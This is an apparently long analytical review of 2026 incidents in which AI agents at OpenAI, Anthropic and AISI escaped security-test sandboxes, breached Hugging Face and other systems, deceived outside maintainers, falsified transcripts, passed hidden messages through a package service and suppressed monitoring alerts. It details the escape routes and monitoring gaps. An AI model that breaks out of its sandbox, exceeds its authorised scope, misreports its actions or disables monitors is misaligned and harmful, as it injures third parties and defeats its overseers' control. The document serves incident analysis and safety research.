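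The AI agents that did much of this reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One reported on an agent that had proposed a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

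The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since some agents had falsified parts of theirs. METR's first search for deception missed this completely. The falsifications it later found were easy to spot, but more skilful ones would have been harder to see.

The agreement with OpenAI set seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

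OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

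There is a strong case that METR's investigation was too narrow to count as independent. OpenAI set the dates, selected the early transcripts and controlled what METR could publish. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

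METR says OpenAI was forthcoming and improved the evidence when METR pointed out gaps. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice. On 3 August METR proposed a fuller set of transcripts, but OpenAI decided this would take too long. After METR warned in its next draft that it had seen only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

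METR tested the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. It traced 93 messages to the exact action and found a likely author for six more. This is good evidence that METR saw nearly all the agents that used the main message board, so its report is an outside check on what those agents did and wrote. The report isn't a check on OpenAI's training or safeguards, because the agreement excluded both.

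### The reviews of Anthropic and AISI

METR had called for much deeper access soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full investigation needs. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, comes closer to this standard than OpenAI's did.

| | What METR asks for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
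|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, covering just over 90% of activity on the main message board | Wide access, including runs outside the period of the incidents |
| Running the models involved | All of them | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not specified |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
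| Training | Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Excluded | Not specified |

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. The biggest open question is whether METR will have access to training. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training, and METR could not continue the search without access.

AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. An outside view would be useful because AISI was investigating a failure in its own test and worked closely with Anthropic, which made the model. AISI had no information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so its ideas about the role of training are educated guesses.

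Neither METR review had been published when Anthropic and AISI reported their findings. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can at least check its interpretation of that run.

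## Bugs and vulnerabilities in the software around the model

A sandbox consists of ordinary programs, which contain mistakes. A mistake that lets an agent do something the sandbox should prevent is a vulnerability, and agents in a security test are already looking for vulnerabilities. Such mistakes explain very well how OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test, but much less about the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, where the connection was already open.

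### The layers around an agent

Suppose an agent needs to install a program. It writes a command, and a tool runner (the part of the scaffold that carries out commands) passes it to a container, a walled-off area of a computer with its own files and programs. The container shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Testers therefore often put the container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, so that an agent that breaks out of the container is still inside the virtual machine. Network rules outside the virtual machine determine which addresses the agent can contact. In OpenAI's tests, those rules blocked public websites, so the request went to the internal package service, which supplied the program.

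All of these layers depend on large amounts of code. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, and nobody has proved that it, or almost any other software in a typical sandbox, is free of exploitable bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes most software as "riddled with bugs", and the company's bug-hunting supports this. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used Claude to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. It knew of repairs for only 629, about one in eight.

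### How a closed test gained internet access

OpenAI's package service was Artifactory, a product from the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. It was dangerous because agents could send it requests and it could contact the internet. If a flaw let an agent choose what the service contacted, the agent could reach the internet through it, even with every rule about the agent's own connections still in force.

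According to OpenAI, an agent first tried to use the service in this way on 8 May and failed. Others succeeded later that month. The June takeover of the service relied on a different flaw, which made the service accept a forged credential and issue a real administrator's credential in return. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, it blocked the functions with the known flaws and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed. But the rebuilt service had another flaw that neither company knew about, and agents were back on the internet less than two days after the service came online.

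On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection as designed, but the agent then got out through the package service, an existing gap in the boundary the controls were protecting.

It was unclear at first how many flaws the agents had used. OpenAI spoke of one zero-day while JFrog spoke of several, as it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* pointed out. OpenAI's later technical report describes at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory alone. The agents also needed flaws in Hugging Face's servers to do damage there. On 19 July, agents broke into one of OpenAI's own machines through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public.

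The number of agents made such discoveries much more likely. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 agents working independently will find it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent could share its discovery with the rest. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU-hours, which is more than 340 years of work for a single AI chip, and few software makers have ever tested a product against that much effort.

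### Faster repairs or more layers

JFrog argues that the speed of repair now matters most in security. It says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, and that JFrog released a fix to all its customers.

OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July, nearly six weeks after agents had first reached the internet through the service. Agents then used more unknown flaws on 8, 9 and 13 July. "Fully patched" software is patched only against the flaws that people have found. In late August, JFrog published several more flaws, including a critical one that could give an attacker administrator access. It affected early versions of release 7.161, which had included the July fix.

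Fast repair protects other customers once somebody has reported a flaw, but it does little against an agent that finds the flaw first. JFrog also has a commercial reason to prefer being judged by how quickly it fixes flaws rather than by how many its product has. Its other advice, to assume that agents will find and use anything within reach, seems more useful for testers.

OpenAI draws a different lesson, that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust. It now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another for the wider group of machines. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

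The value of layered defenses depends on whether the layers are independent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting through each of two layers. Its chance of getting through both is one in 10,000 if the layers fail independently, but one in 100 if the same flaw opens both. Before July, OpenAI had several layers, but one service offered a way around most of them. Such hidden connections are hard to rule out because layers that look separate may share a kernel, a password or a supplier.

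### Incidents that needed no bug

In Anthropic's incidents, Claude reached the internet through what Anthropic calls "an open path", so even perfect sandbox software would not have prevented them. The only software flaws that mattered were in the systems of real companies, which Claude entered through weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login.

AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so even a bug-free sandbox would have let Mythos 5 send the same deceptive messages to the GitHub project's maintainers.

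Some cases at OpenAI fall in between. On 26 May, agents with controlled web access used other people's exposed credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face, and sent further requests through it. The security firm Asymmetric Security found something similar in a 48-hour study of public traces of OpenAI agents. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on what looked like a data research task used outside services to gain full web access despite the limits of their sandbox. If an approved website will fetch other pages on request, permission to use that website can amount to permission to use the whole web, even if the sandbox's software is working correctly.

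### What it takes to prove that software is safe

Ordinary testing checks only the inputs that someone tries, and a 100-byte input has more than 10^240 possible values. The goal of formal verification is to cover all of them with a mathematical proof.

The work starts with a specification, an exact statement of what a program must always or never do. A package service's specification might require it to contact only addresses on the approved list, whatever an agent sends. Engineers also need a mathematical model of how the programming language or processor behaves. They then write a proof that the program always meets the specification if the real machine behaves like the model. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof.

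Historically, formal verification was extremely labor-intensive. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. As a crude estimate, verifying the 30 million lines of Linux at the same rate would take almost 70,000 person-years, which is why nobody has tried.

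AI has since made the proofs much easier to write. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that the task suits language models because the checker will reject any proof with a hallucinated step, and the model can try again.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many inputs to see if it crashes, and turned them into specifications. It then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Because these libraries had already been heavily tested, the result is also good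 evidence of how many bugs testing can miss.

Other projects have gone further in some respects. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86 processors. These are far more widely used than the RISC-V processors in Anthropic's proofs, but harder to model.

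### What the proofs leave out

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the 123-library project's proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but don't show that a library handles its input correctly. The proofs apply to 239 points at which a test feeds data into a library.

This gap matters a great deal for sandboxes. OpenAI's package service was running normally when it accepted a forged credential and granted access it should have refused, so a proof that the service never crashed would not have ruled out this flaw.

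The proofs also hold only if the processor and Linux behave as the mathematical model describes, so even a correct proof about a program doesn't protect it from an attacker who controls the kernel underneath. The agents that attacked OpenAI's machines on 19 July did so through a flaw in Linux.

A stronger specification would help, but someone has to think of it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. For example, a rule might say that a package service may contact only approved addresses. OpenAI's agents passed messages to each other by writing them into the names of folders on the service. A service that allowed this could still obey the rule, because the messages never left the internal network. Google DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal depend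 on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. That is much better than having to trust everything, but it is still a lot to get right.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified". For a sandbox, the phrase should mean at least that the proof covers every service the agent can reach and the settings those services actually run with. None of the projects above attempts this. They also deal only with conventional software, since nobody knows how to specify exactly what good behaviour is for the model itself.

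### Why the agents looked for a way out

There is good evidence that the package-service flaws were necessary for the Hugging Face attack. Agents failed to get out when the flaws they knew about were blocked, and succeeded once they found another.

But the flaws don't explain why the agents were looking for them. The agent that first tried to get out, on 8 May, had been told to complete a spreadsheet, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. Its attempt failed, so the behaviour appeared before any agent had a working route to the internet.

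In a later experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of its usual level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's released coding product. Instructions can't repair a vulnerability, so this experiment also suggests that a model's setup strongly affects whether it looks for one.

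Many security engineers would say the agents' reasons shouldn't matter, because containment should never depend on a model's good behavior. AISI (2026) took this position after its own incident, writing that test environments must keep agents from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". The argument is strong because testers run a new model to find out what it will do, so they can't safely rely on a sandbox that works only if the model behaves well.

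This rule for building tests is sound but demanding, because each new model may be better at breaking out than the last. The surest way to follow it is to remove connections instead of trying to make them perfectly secure. After the incident, OpenAI first cut off all outbound network access from the environment, then removed the package service from it completely. Testers can make up for some of the lost access by loading the necessary software in advance.

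That won't work for a test like AISI's, where internet access is part of the design. To keep the agent from deceiving a stranger, AISI would have to check every message before it went out or rely partly on the model's restraint.

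## Immature engineering practice

Software flaws let OpenAI's agents reach the internet, but people had decided what the agents could connect to, what their prompts said, who monitored them, and whether to continue after a warning. Many critics think such decisions explain the 2026 incidents better than the models' own characteristics do.

### The objection to "rogue AI"

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that AI companies are "ordinary firms that cut corners". She thinks OpenAI's apology also worked as an advertisement, because it described models so capable that they hacked a real company by accident. She doesn't think OpenAI staged the attack. She worries that lawmakers will respond with kill switches for over-powerful machines instead of the audits, incident reporting and liability needed to deal with careless companies.

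Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that basic engineering practice could have "perfectly prevented" the Hugging Face attack, and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. The writer Cal Newport blames OpenAI's "sloppiness" and argues that these systems are designed to get around network restrictions.

Newport's last point is wrong about this test, which measured whether an agent could exploit one specified vulnerability, not whether it could break into its testers' network. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, without malicious goals. In that sense, a company's agents can go rogue even if the company also cut corners.

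The charge of hype is also weaker than it seems, because OpenAI may well benefit from stories about powerful models whether or not they are true. Anthropic had an interest in its first account too, since that account leaned towards operational failure, which reflected better on the models Anthropic sells. A better test of the engineering explanation is what each organisation failed to do.

### Settings nobody checked

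Anthropic's incidents are the simplest case. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the test environments. Neither company knew about the connection until late July, although the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported that month happened in April.

A simple script can check for this mistake by trying to load a few public websites from the agent's machine before the agent starts. If any of them responds, the test doesn't begin. This check would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It wouldn't have caught the problem at OpenAI, where direct requests failed as intended but the agents reached the internet through the package service.

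Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. That layer belonged to another company, so each side could easily assume that the other had checked it. When Anthropic searched its own recent tests, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to outside systems being compromised. Such mistakes seem to be fairly common and usually harmless, which may be why nobody had treated them as urgent.

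At OpenAI, the agents' machines could reach a service with its own internet connection. Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that this access was "entirely unnecessary". That is easier to say in hindsight, because agents do need to install software. But OpenAI removed the service from the environment after the attack, so it evidently decided that it could manage without the service.

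### Prompts that didn't state the scope

Anthropic stated in its prompts that the agent had no internet access, but never told it to stay off the internet. An agent that finds a working connection learns that the prompt was wrong, and has no instruction against using the connection. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to list the allowed targets and actions.

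AISI's prompts had a similar gap, with no rule against deceiving real people. Testers have a good reason to switch off cyber classifiers, which would block the hacking they want to measure. But they could still have told the agent to leave strangers alone, because that instruction doesn't make the intended task harder.

### Monitoring that came too late

OpenAI already used AI to monitor its models' chains of thought during many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

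This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI refined its monitoring using lessons from this incident, and a monitor usually does better on an attack its designers have studied than on a new kind.

Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. At AISI, general security monitoring took three days to detect the out-of-scope actions, while stopping the runs was comparatively quick.

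### Risk judgements that went out of date

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other tests, so it knew how to limit access without removing it completely.

Anthropic made a similar omission during a major security effort. In April it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. "What this work missed was evaluations," Anthropic writes, especially those run by outside companies. This is a serious gap because developers use evaluations to find out what new models can do, and a risk judgement based on the previous model is least reliable during those tests.

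### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's failures are harder to excuse, because people at the company saw parts of the problem weeks before the attack.

The first signs came in May, when agents tried to get out through the package service and began leaving each other notes there. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file used somebody else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face. OpenAI pieced these events together in its later investigation, so they are warnings only in hindsight. But around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to.

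On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was checking many machines for open services. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. By then, agents had held administrator control of the package service for several hours.

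The run continued until the agents' activity knocked the service offline on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that somebody had taken over the service. They shut it down and built a replacement without the flaws they knew about. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

The company's staff had identified the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know that it existed or why it mattered. They seem to have treated the problem as a compromised server, and they repaired the server. If they had known that agents had been cooperating for weeks, they would have had a strong reason to ask why before restarting the tests.

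Staff had some reason to let the June run continue. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe machines, so an alert about probing could look like normal test activity. But the staff had also found the message board, which was not part of the test.

Unknown flaws explain how the agents got out on 8 July, but not why the tests were running that day. OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

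According to a Financial Times report quoted by The Stack, OpenAI had received an earlier warning that its training methods might end in a "breakaway hacking incident". Models had already escaped from their environments in previous tests. If the report is right, the warning was about how OpenAI trained its models as well as how it contained them.

### The production-setup comparison

OpenAI's later ExploitGym experiment is the best experimental evidence that a test's set-up matters. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it uses for testing research models with a production set-up, meaning the software and system prompt of a released product. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the task, and the production one encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With the production set-up, the tendency to attack infrastructure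 outside the task could fall more than 100-fold.

This suggests the behaviour depended heavily on the model's surroundings. If the models and tasks were otherwise the same, as OpenAI's description implies, the surroundings caused the drop.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an analysis by two researchers at Georgetown University, points out that OpenAI changed several things at once in one context, so the comparison doesn't validate any single technique. The prompt may account for nearly all of the difference because it stated the limits, or the production software may have given the model fewer chances to misbehave. To find out, OpenAI could test all four combinations of old and new prompt with old and new software. It is also not entirely clear which product OpenAI used, because its technical report names ChatGPT in one part and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another.

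OpenAI also calls the experiments preliminary, and a drop that "can" exceed 100-fold may be much smaller for some models or tasks. Even a reliable 100-fold drop might not be enough for a test with tens of thousands of agents. If the production set-up cut the share of agents that attack outside systems from 10% under the generic prompt to 0.1%, 30 out of 30,000 agents would still attack, and any one of them could share what it found with the rest.

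If a model often attacks infrastructure unless its instructions discourage this, the testers' poor prompt and the model's bad default explain the result equally well.

In a separate experiment, OpenAI ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run, on records from the Hugging Face attack. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. This supports using such systems in tests, but the agents in those records didn't know about the reviewer and weren't trying to get past it.

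### What safety science adds

Accident researchers have long studied how organisations with competent staff let disasters develop. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply several ideas from this research to 18 documented cases of AI agents breaking rules, including the attacks at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

A latent condition is a weakness that does no damage until something else goes wrong. Anthropic's open connection was harmless as long as every agent could reach its simulated target. The prompt's lack of a defined scope and the absence of live monitoring were also harmless until an agent went online. Accidents become likely when several such weaknesses occur together, and Lemieux and Abouzeid find that isolation, monitoring, prompts and arrangements with partners failed together. The victim's defences can also have latent weaknesses. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that Hugging Face's security software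 detected the first signs of the attack but failed to alert the staff on call.

Another idea is the incubation period, in which warnings build up without anyone recognising what they mean. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply this idea to the seven weeks between the first message on OpenAI's package service and the July outage. The idea fits well because different people had different pieces of the evidence.

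The sociologist Diane Vaughan's "normalisation of deviance" describes how people come to accept a warning sign because nothing terrible happened the last time they saw it. OpenAI's decision to let the June run continue looks like an example, but Lemieux and Abouzeid treat this only as a hypothesis, since one episode per organisation can't show that staff repeatedly accepted such signs. Testing it would require records of earlier alerts and what staff decided about them.

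There is also little evidence of drift, the gradual movement towards unsafe practice under pressure to save time or money. OpenAI hasn't shown how it weighed the decision to restart on 7 July, so we can't tell whether a deadline played any part. It did face competition. According to Newport, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, argues that such competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own.

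A larger problem is that Lemieux and Abouzeid examined only cases where something had gone wrong. Many tests probably had the same weaknesses and caused no harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that without those cases for comparison, the theories can describe the incidents but can't show which weaknesses caused them.

Safety science also gives some reason to doubt that good practice could have prevented every incident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, small failures will sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw. This describes reasonably well how agents used a package service to exchange messages and then to attack another company, but not Anthropic's incidents, which a simple check would probably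 have prevented, or OpenAI's decision in June, when staff had already found the message board.

### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its tests adequately and misled the public about safety. It seeks civil penalties and court orders that would force the company to change its practices.

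There is strong evidence that some kind of escape was foreseeable, since an internal team had seen agents on the internet in May. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents on a particular company. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If many of these incidents happened before July and OpenAI's staff knew about them then, the case for foreseeability would be stronger. If OpenAI found most of them afterwards, they would show how widespread the problem was, but not that the company ignored it.

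OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents elsewhere make it unlikely that carelessness specific to OpenAI is the whole explanation. But that doesn't rebut the allegation about warnings, because OpenAI had evidence from its own systems.

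Bonta doesn't rely on bad engineering alone either. He also accuses OpenAI of developing models that ignore instructions, cheat and conceal their misbehaviour.

### When the instructions were correct

AISI's test provides partial evidence that engineering mistakes don't fully explain the incidents. AISI misconfigured the prompt in only some of the runs, and agents sometimes went out of scope even when the instructions were correct.

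This shows that the misconfigured prompt can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the set-up may still have contributed, because even the correct prompt contained no rule against deceiving people, and the runs that used it had open internet access and no live monitoring.

Immature engineering explains the behaviour of OpenAI's agents less well. They worked around an explicit rule to use only the specified vulnerability. That rule covered how to solve the task and didn't mention other companies' systems, but some agents still recognised that attacking those systems might not be allowed. In a passage OpenAI quoted, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then gave the goal of finding a solution as a reason to continue. A clearer prompt would have told this agent little that it hadn't already worked out.

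Clearer information seems to help some models. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic reran it with added signs that its attack was unauthorised.

Differences between models are the strongest evidence that poor engineering practice isn't the only cause. The five other models in AISI's test also had open internet access and no live monitoring, yet AISI found no out-of-scope actions in their 44 combined runs. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those runs would have gone out of scope. The comparison is rough because the runs weren't fully independent, but poor engineering practice common to all the models tested can't easily explain such a large difference.

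### How testing has changed

All three organisations have changed their testing since July, though some of the measures are still in progress.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | High-risk work gets no direct or indirect access, except through a controlled cache where needed | Off by default and checked before every test | Staff must justify access instead of granting it by default |
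| Tasks and prompts | Training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken | Prompts must state the scope; outside testers must confirm that tasks are solvable | Extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable |
| Monitoring | AI monitors read the reasoning in all tool-using tests of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | A classifier blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person | Live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions |
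| Past tests | Reviewed millions of training and test runs | Reviewed 141,006 security-test runs in July, then searched more widely | Auditing past tests for similar behaviour |

Anthropic also asks outside testers to let the model try to escape the sandbox before the real test starts, without internet access and under close human supervision. This is a sensible use of the model's own skill, but a short trial might miss what OpenAI's agents found over many thousands of attempts.

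OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may matter more than the extra monitoring. On 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and staff investigated, but the run continued because nobody thought it needed to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules should make it harder for a team to restart tests without knowing what its colleagues have seen, but they will help only if staff classify the next strange event as severe.

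When automated monitors at Anthropic flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Monitoring systems also need protection from the agents they monitor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

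## Unsolvable tasks, long runs and contact between agents

Weak controls let agents attack real companies, but they don't explain why some agents looked for a way out while thousands of others in the same sandboxes apparently didn't. OpenAI blames the Hugging Face attack on a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents.

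There is good evidence that blocked tasks raise the risk of harm, and weaker evidence that long runs and contact between agents do. It is doubtful that any of these conditions is rare, because OpenAI's agents had been running into blocked tasks and leaving each other notes since May, and OpenAI had deliberately trained its research model to be persistent.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Sometimes the vulnerability that an ExploitGym task specifies can't be used to get the flag. A bug may crash a program without giving an attacker any control over it, and METR says it can be hard to tell whether a bug is exploitable. The agent that started the main message board had a task like this. Its target program threw away the output of the faulty code, so the agent could not use the bug to reveal the flag.

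OpenAI checked its records and found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The other 700 tasks accounted for the remaining 7%. Per task, the ratio is:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. If OpenAI counted each task only once, the agents discussed at most 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

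Part of this gap arises because agents with unsolvable tasks run for hours longer. An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, perhaps before it has noticed that other agents exist. The ratio therefore reflects both a stronger motive to look for help and more time to find it. An unsolvable task leads the agent to the board in both ways.

The number of unsolved tasks may differ from the number of impossible ones. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that remain unsolved. If they are right, models have produced the correct flag for at least 70 of these tasks, presumably by some unintended route. This is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag. The estimate could also be too high.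 Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be possible but too hard for the models that have tried them.

The distinction matters to anyone repairing the benchmark, but it probably makes less difference to the agent's behavior, because the agent has run out of legitimate ideas in either case.

Blocked tasks had caused trouble at OpenAI before ExploitGym. The first escape attempt and the first note in May both came from agents whose ordinary tasks depended on files they couldn't reach. OpenAI says it did not intend the first of these tasks to be impossible.

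### What agents do when ordinary tasks fail

The best experimental evidence comes from outside security testing. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple office tasks, such as summarising a file in two sentences. They simulated everyday errors, including a missing file, a web page that no longer existed and a site that limited the number of requests. They also ran the same tasks without the errors. Nobody tried to trick the agents, and none of the tasks was harmful.

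The researchers define an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error. They found at least one meltdown of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (65%). In half of all meltdowns, the agent didn't tell the user what it had done. Runs with errors contained about 67 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 0.4 per 1,000 in 406 successful runs without errors. The requests were the same, so the errors almost certainly caused the difference.

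Many of these meltdowns were much milder than breaking into a company, such as advising the user to loosen a file's permissions or making unsupported claims about results. AI models did most of the grading, although human experts who checked a sample agreed with 96.5% of the behaviour labels. The 65% figure is good evidence that errors lead agents to exceed the limits of a task, but it does not show how often they attack anyone.

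Some runs were more serious. One agent that didn't have permission to read a file discovered that it had administrator access. It then printed a large amount of data, including the file's secret value and the researchers' own access key for OpenAI's models.

In a trial run, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's public code and read every text file there. One of them was an AI safety test containing requests for bioweapon instructions. The OpenAI account behind the agent was blocked, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

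Lemieux and Abouzeid describe similar behaviour on real websites. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Transluce found it in public records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses. Between 25 May and 21 June, agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks tried three times to exploit sites that they couldn't query normally. The targets were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. All three attempts failed.

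The Australian attempt came minutes after a security service blocked a download. The agent then fetched the same file, which was public anyway, from a server the agency used before publishing its data. Cable and colleagues link two of the three attempts to OpenAI's agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. They also found agents escalating in this way as early as 6 March.

These agents hacked without being instructed to. The records are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because an agent that met the same obstacle and gave up would have left little evidence.

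### Why longer runs carry more risk

OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and often turned to methods further outside the rules as they went on. It had given agents different limits on how much reasoning they could write, some far higher than customers can get. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board.

The simplest explanation is that a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to go out of scope. If the chance is 1% in each hour of work, the total chance is about 5% over five hours and 26% over 30 hours. The hourly chance probably rises as well, because an agent tends to try its best legitimate ideas first, and after 30 hours on an impossible task, most of the ideas it has left are illegitimate.

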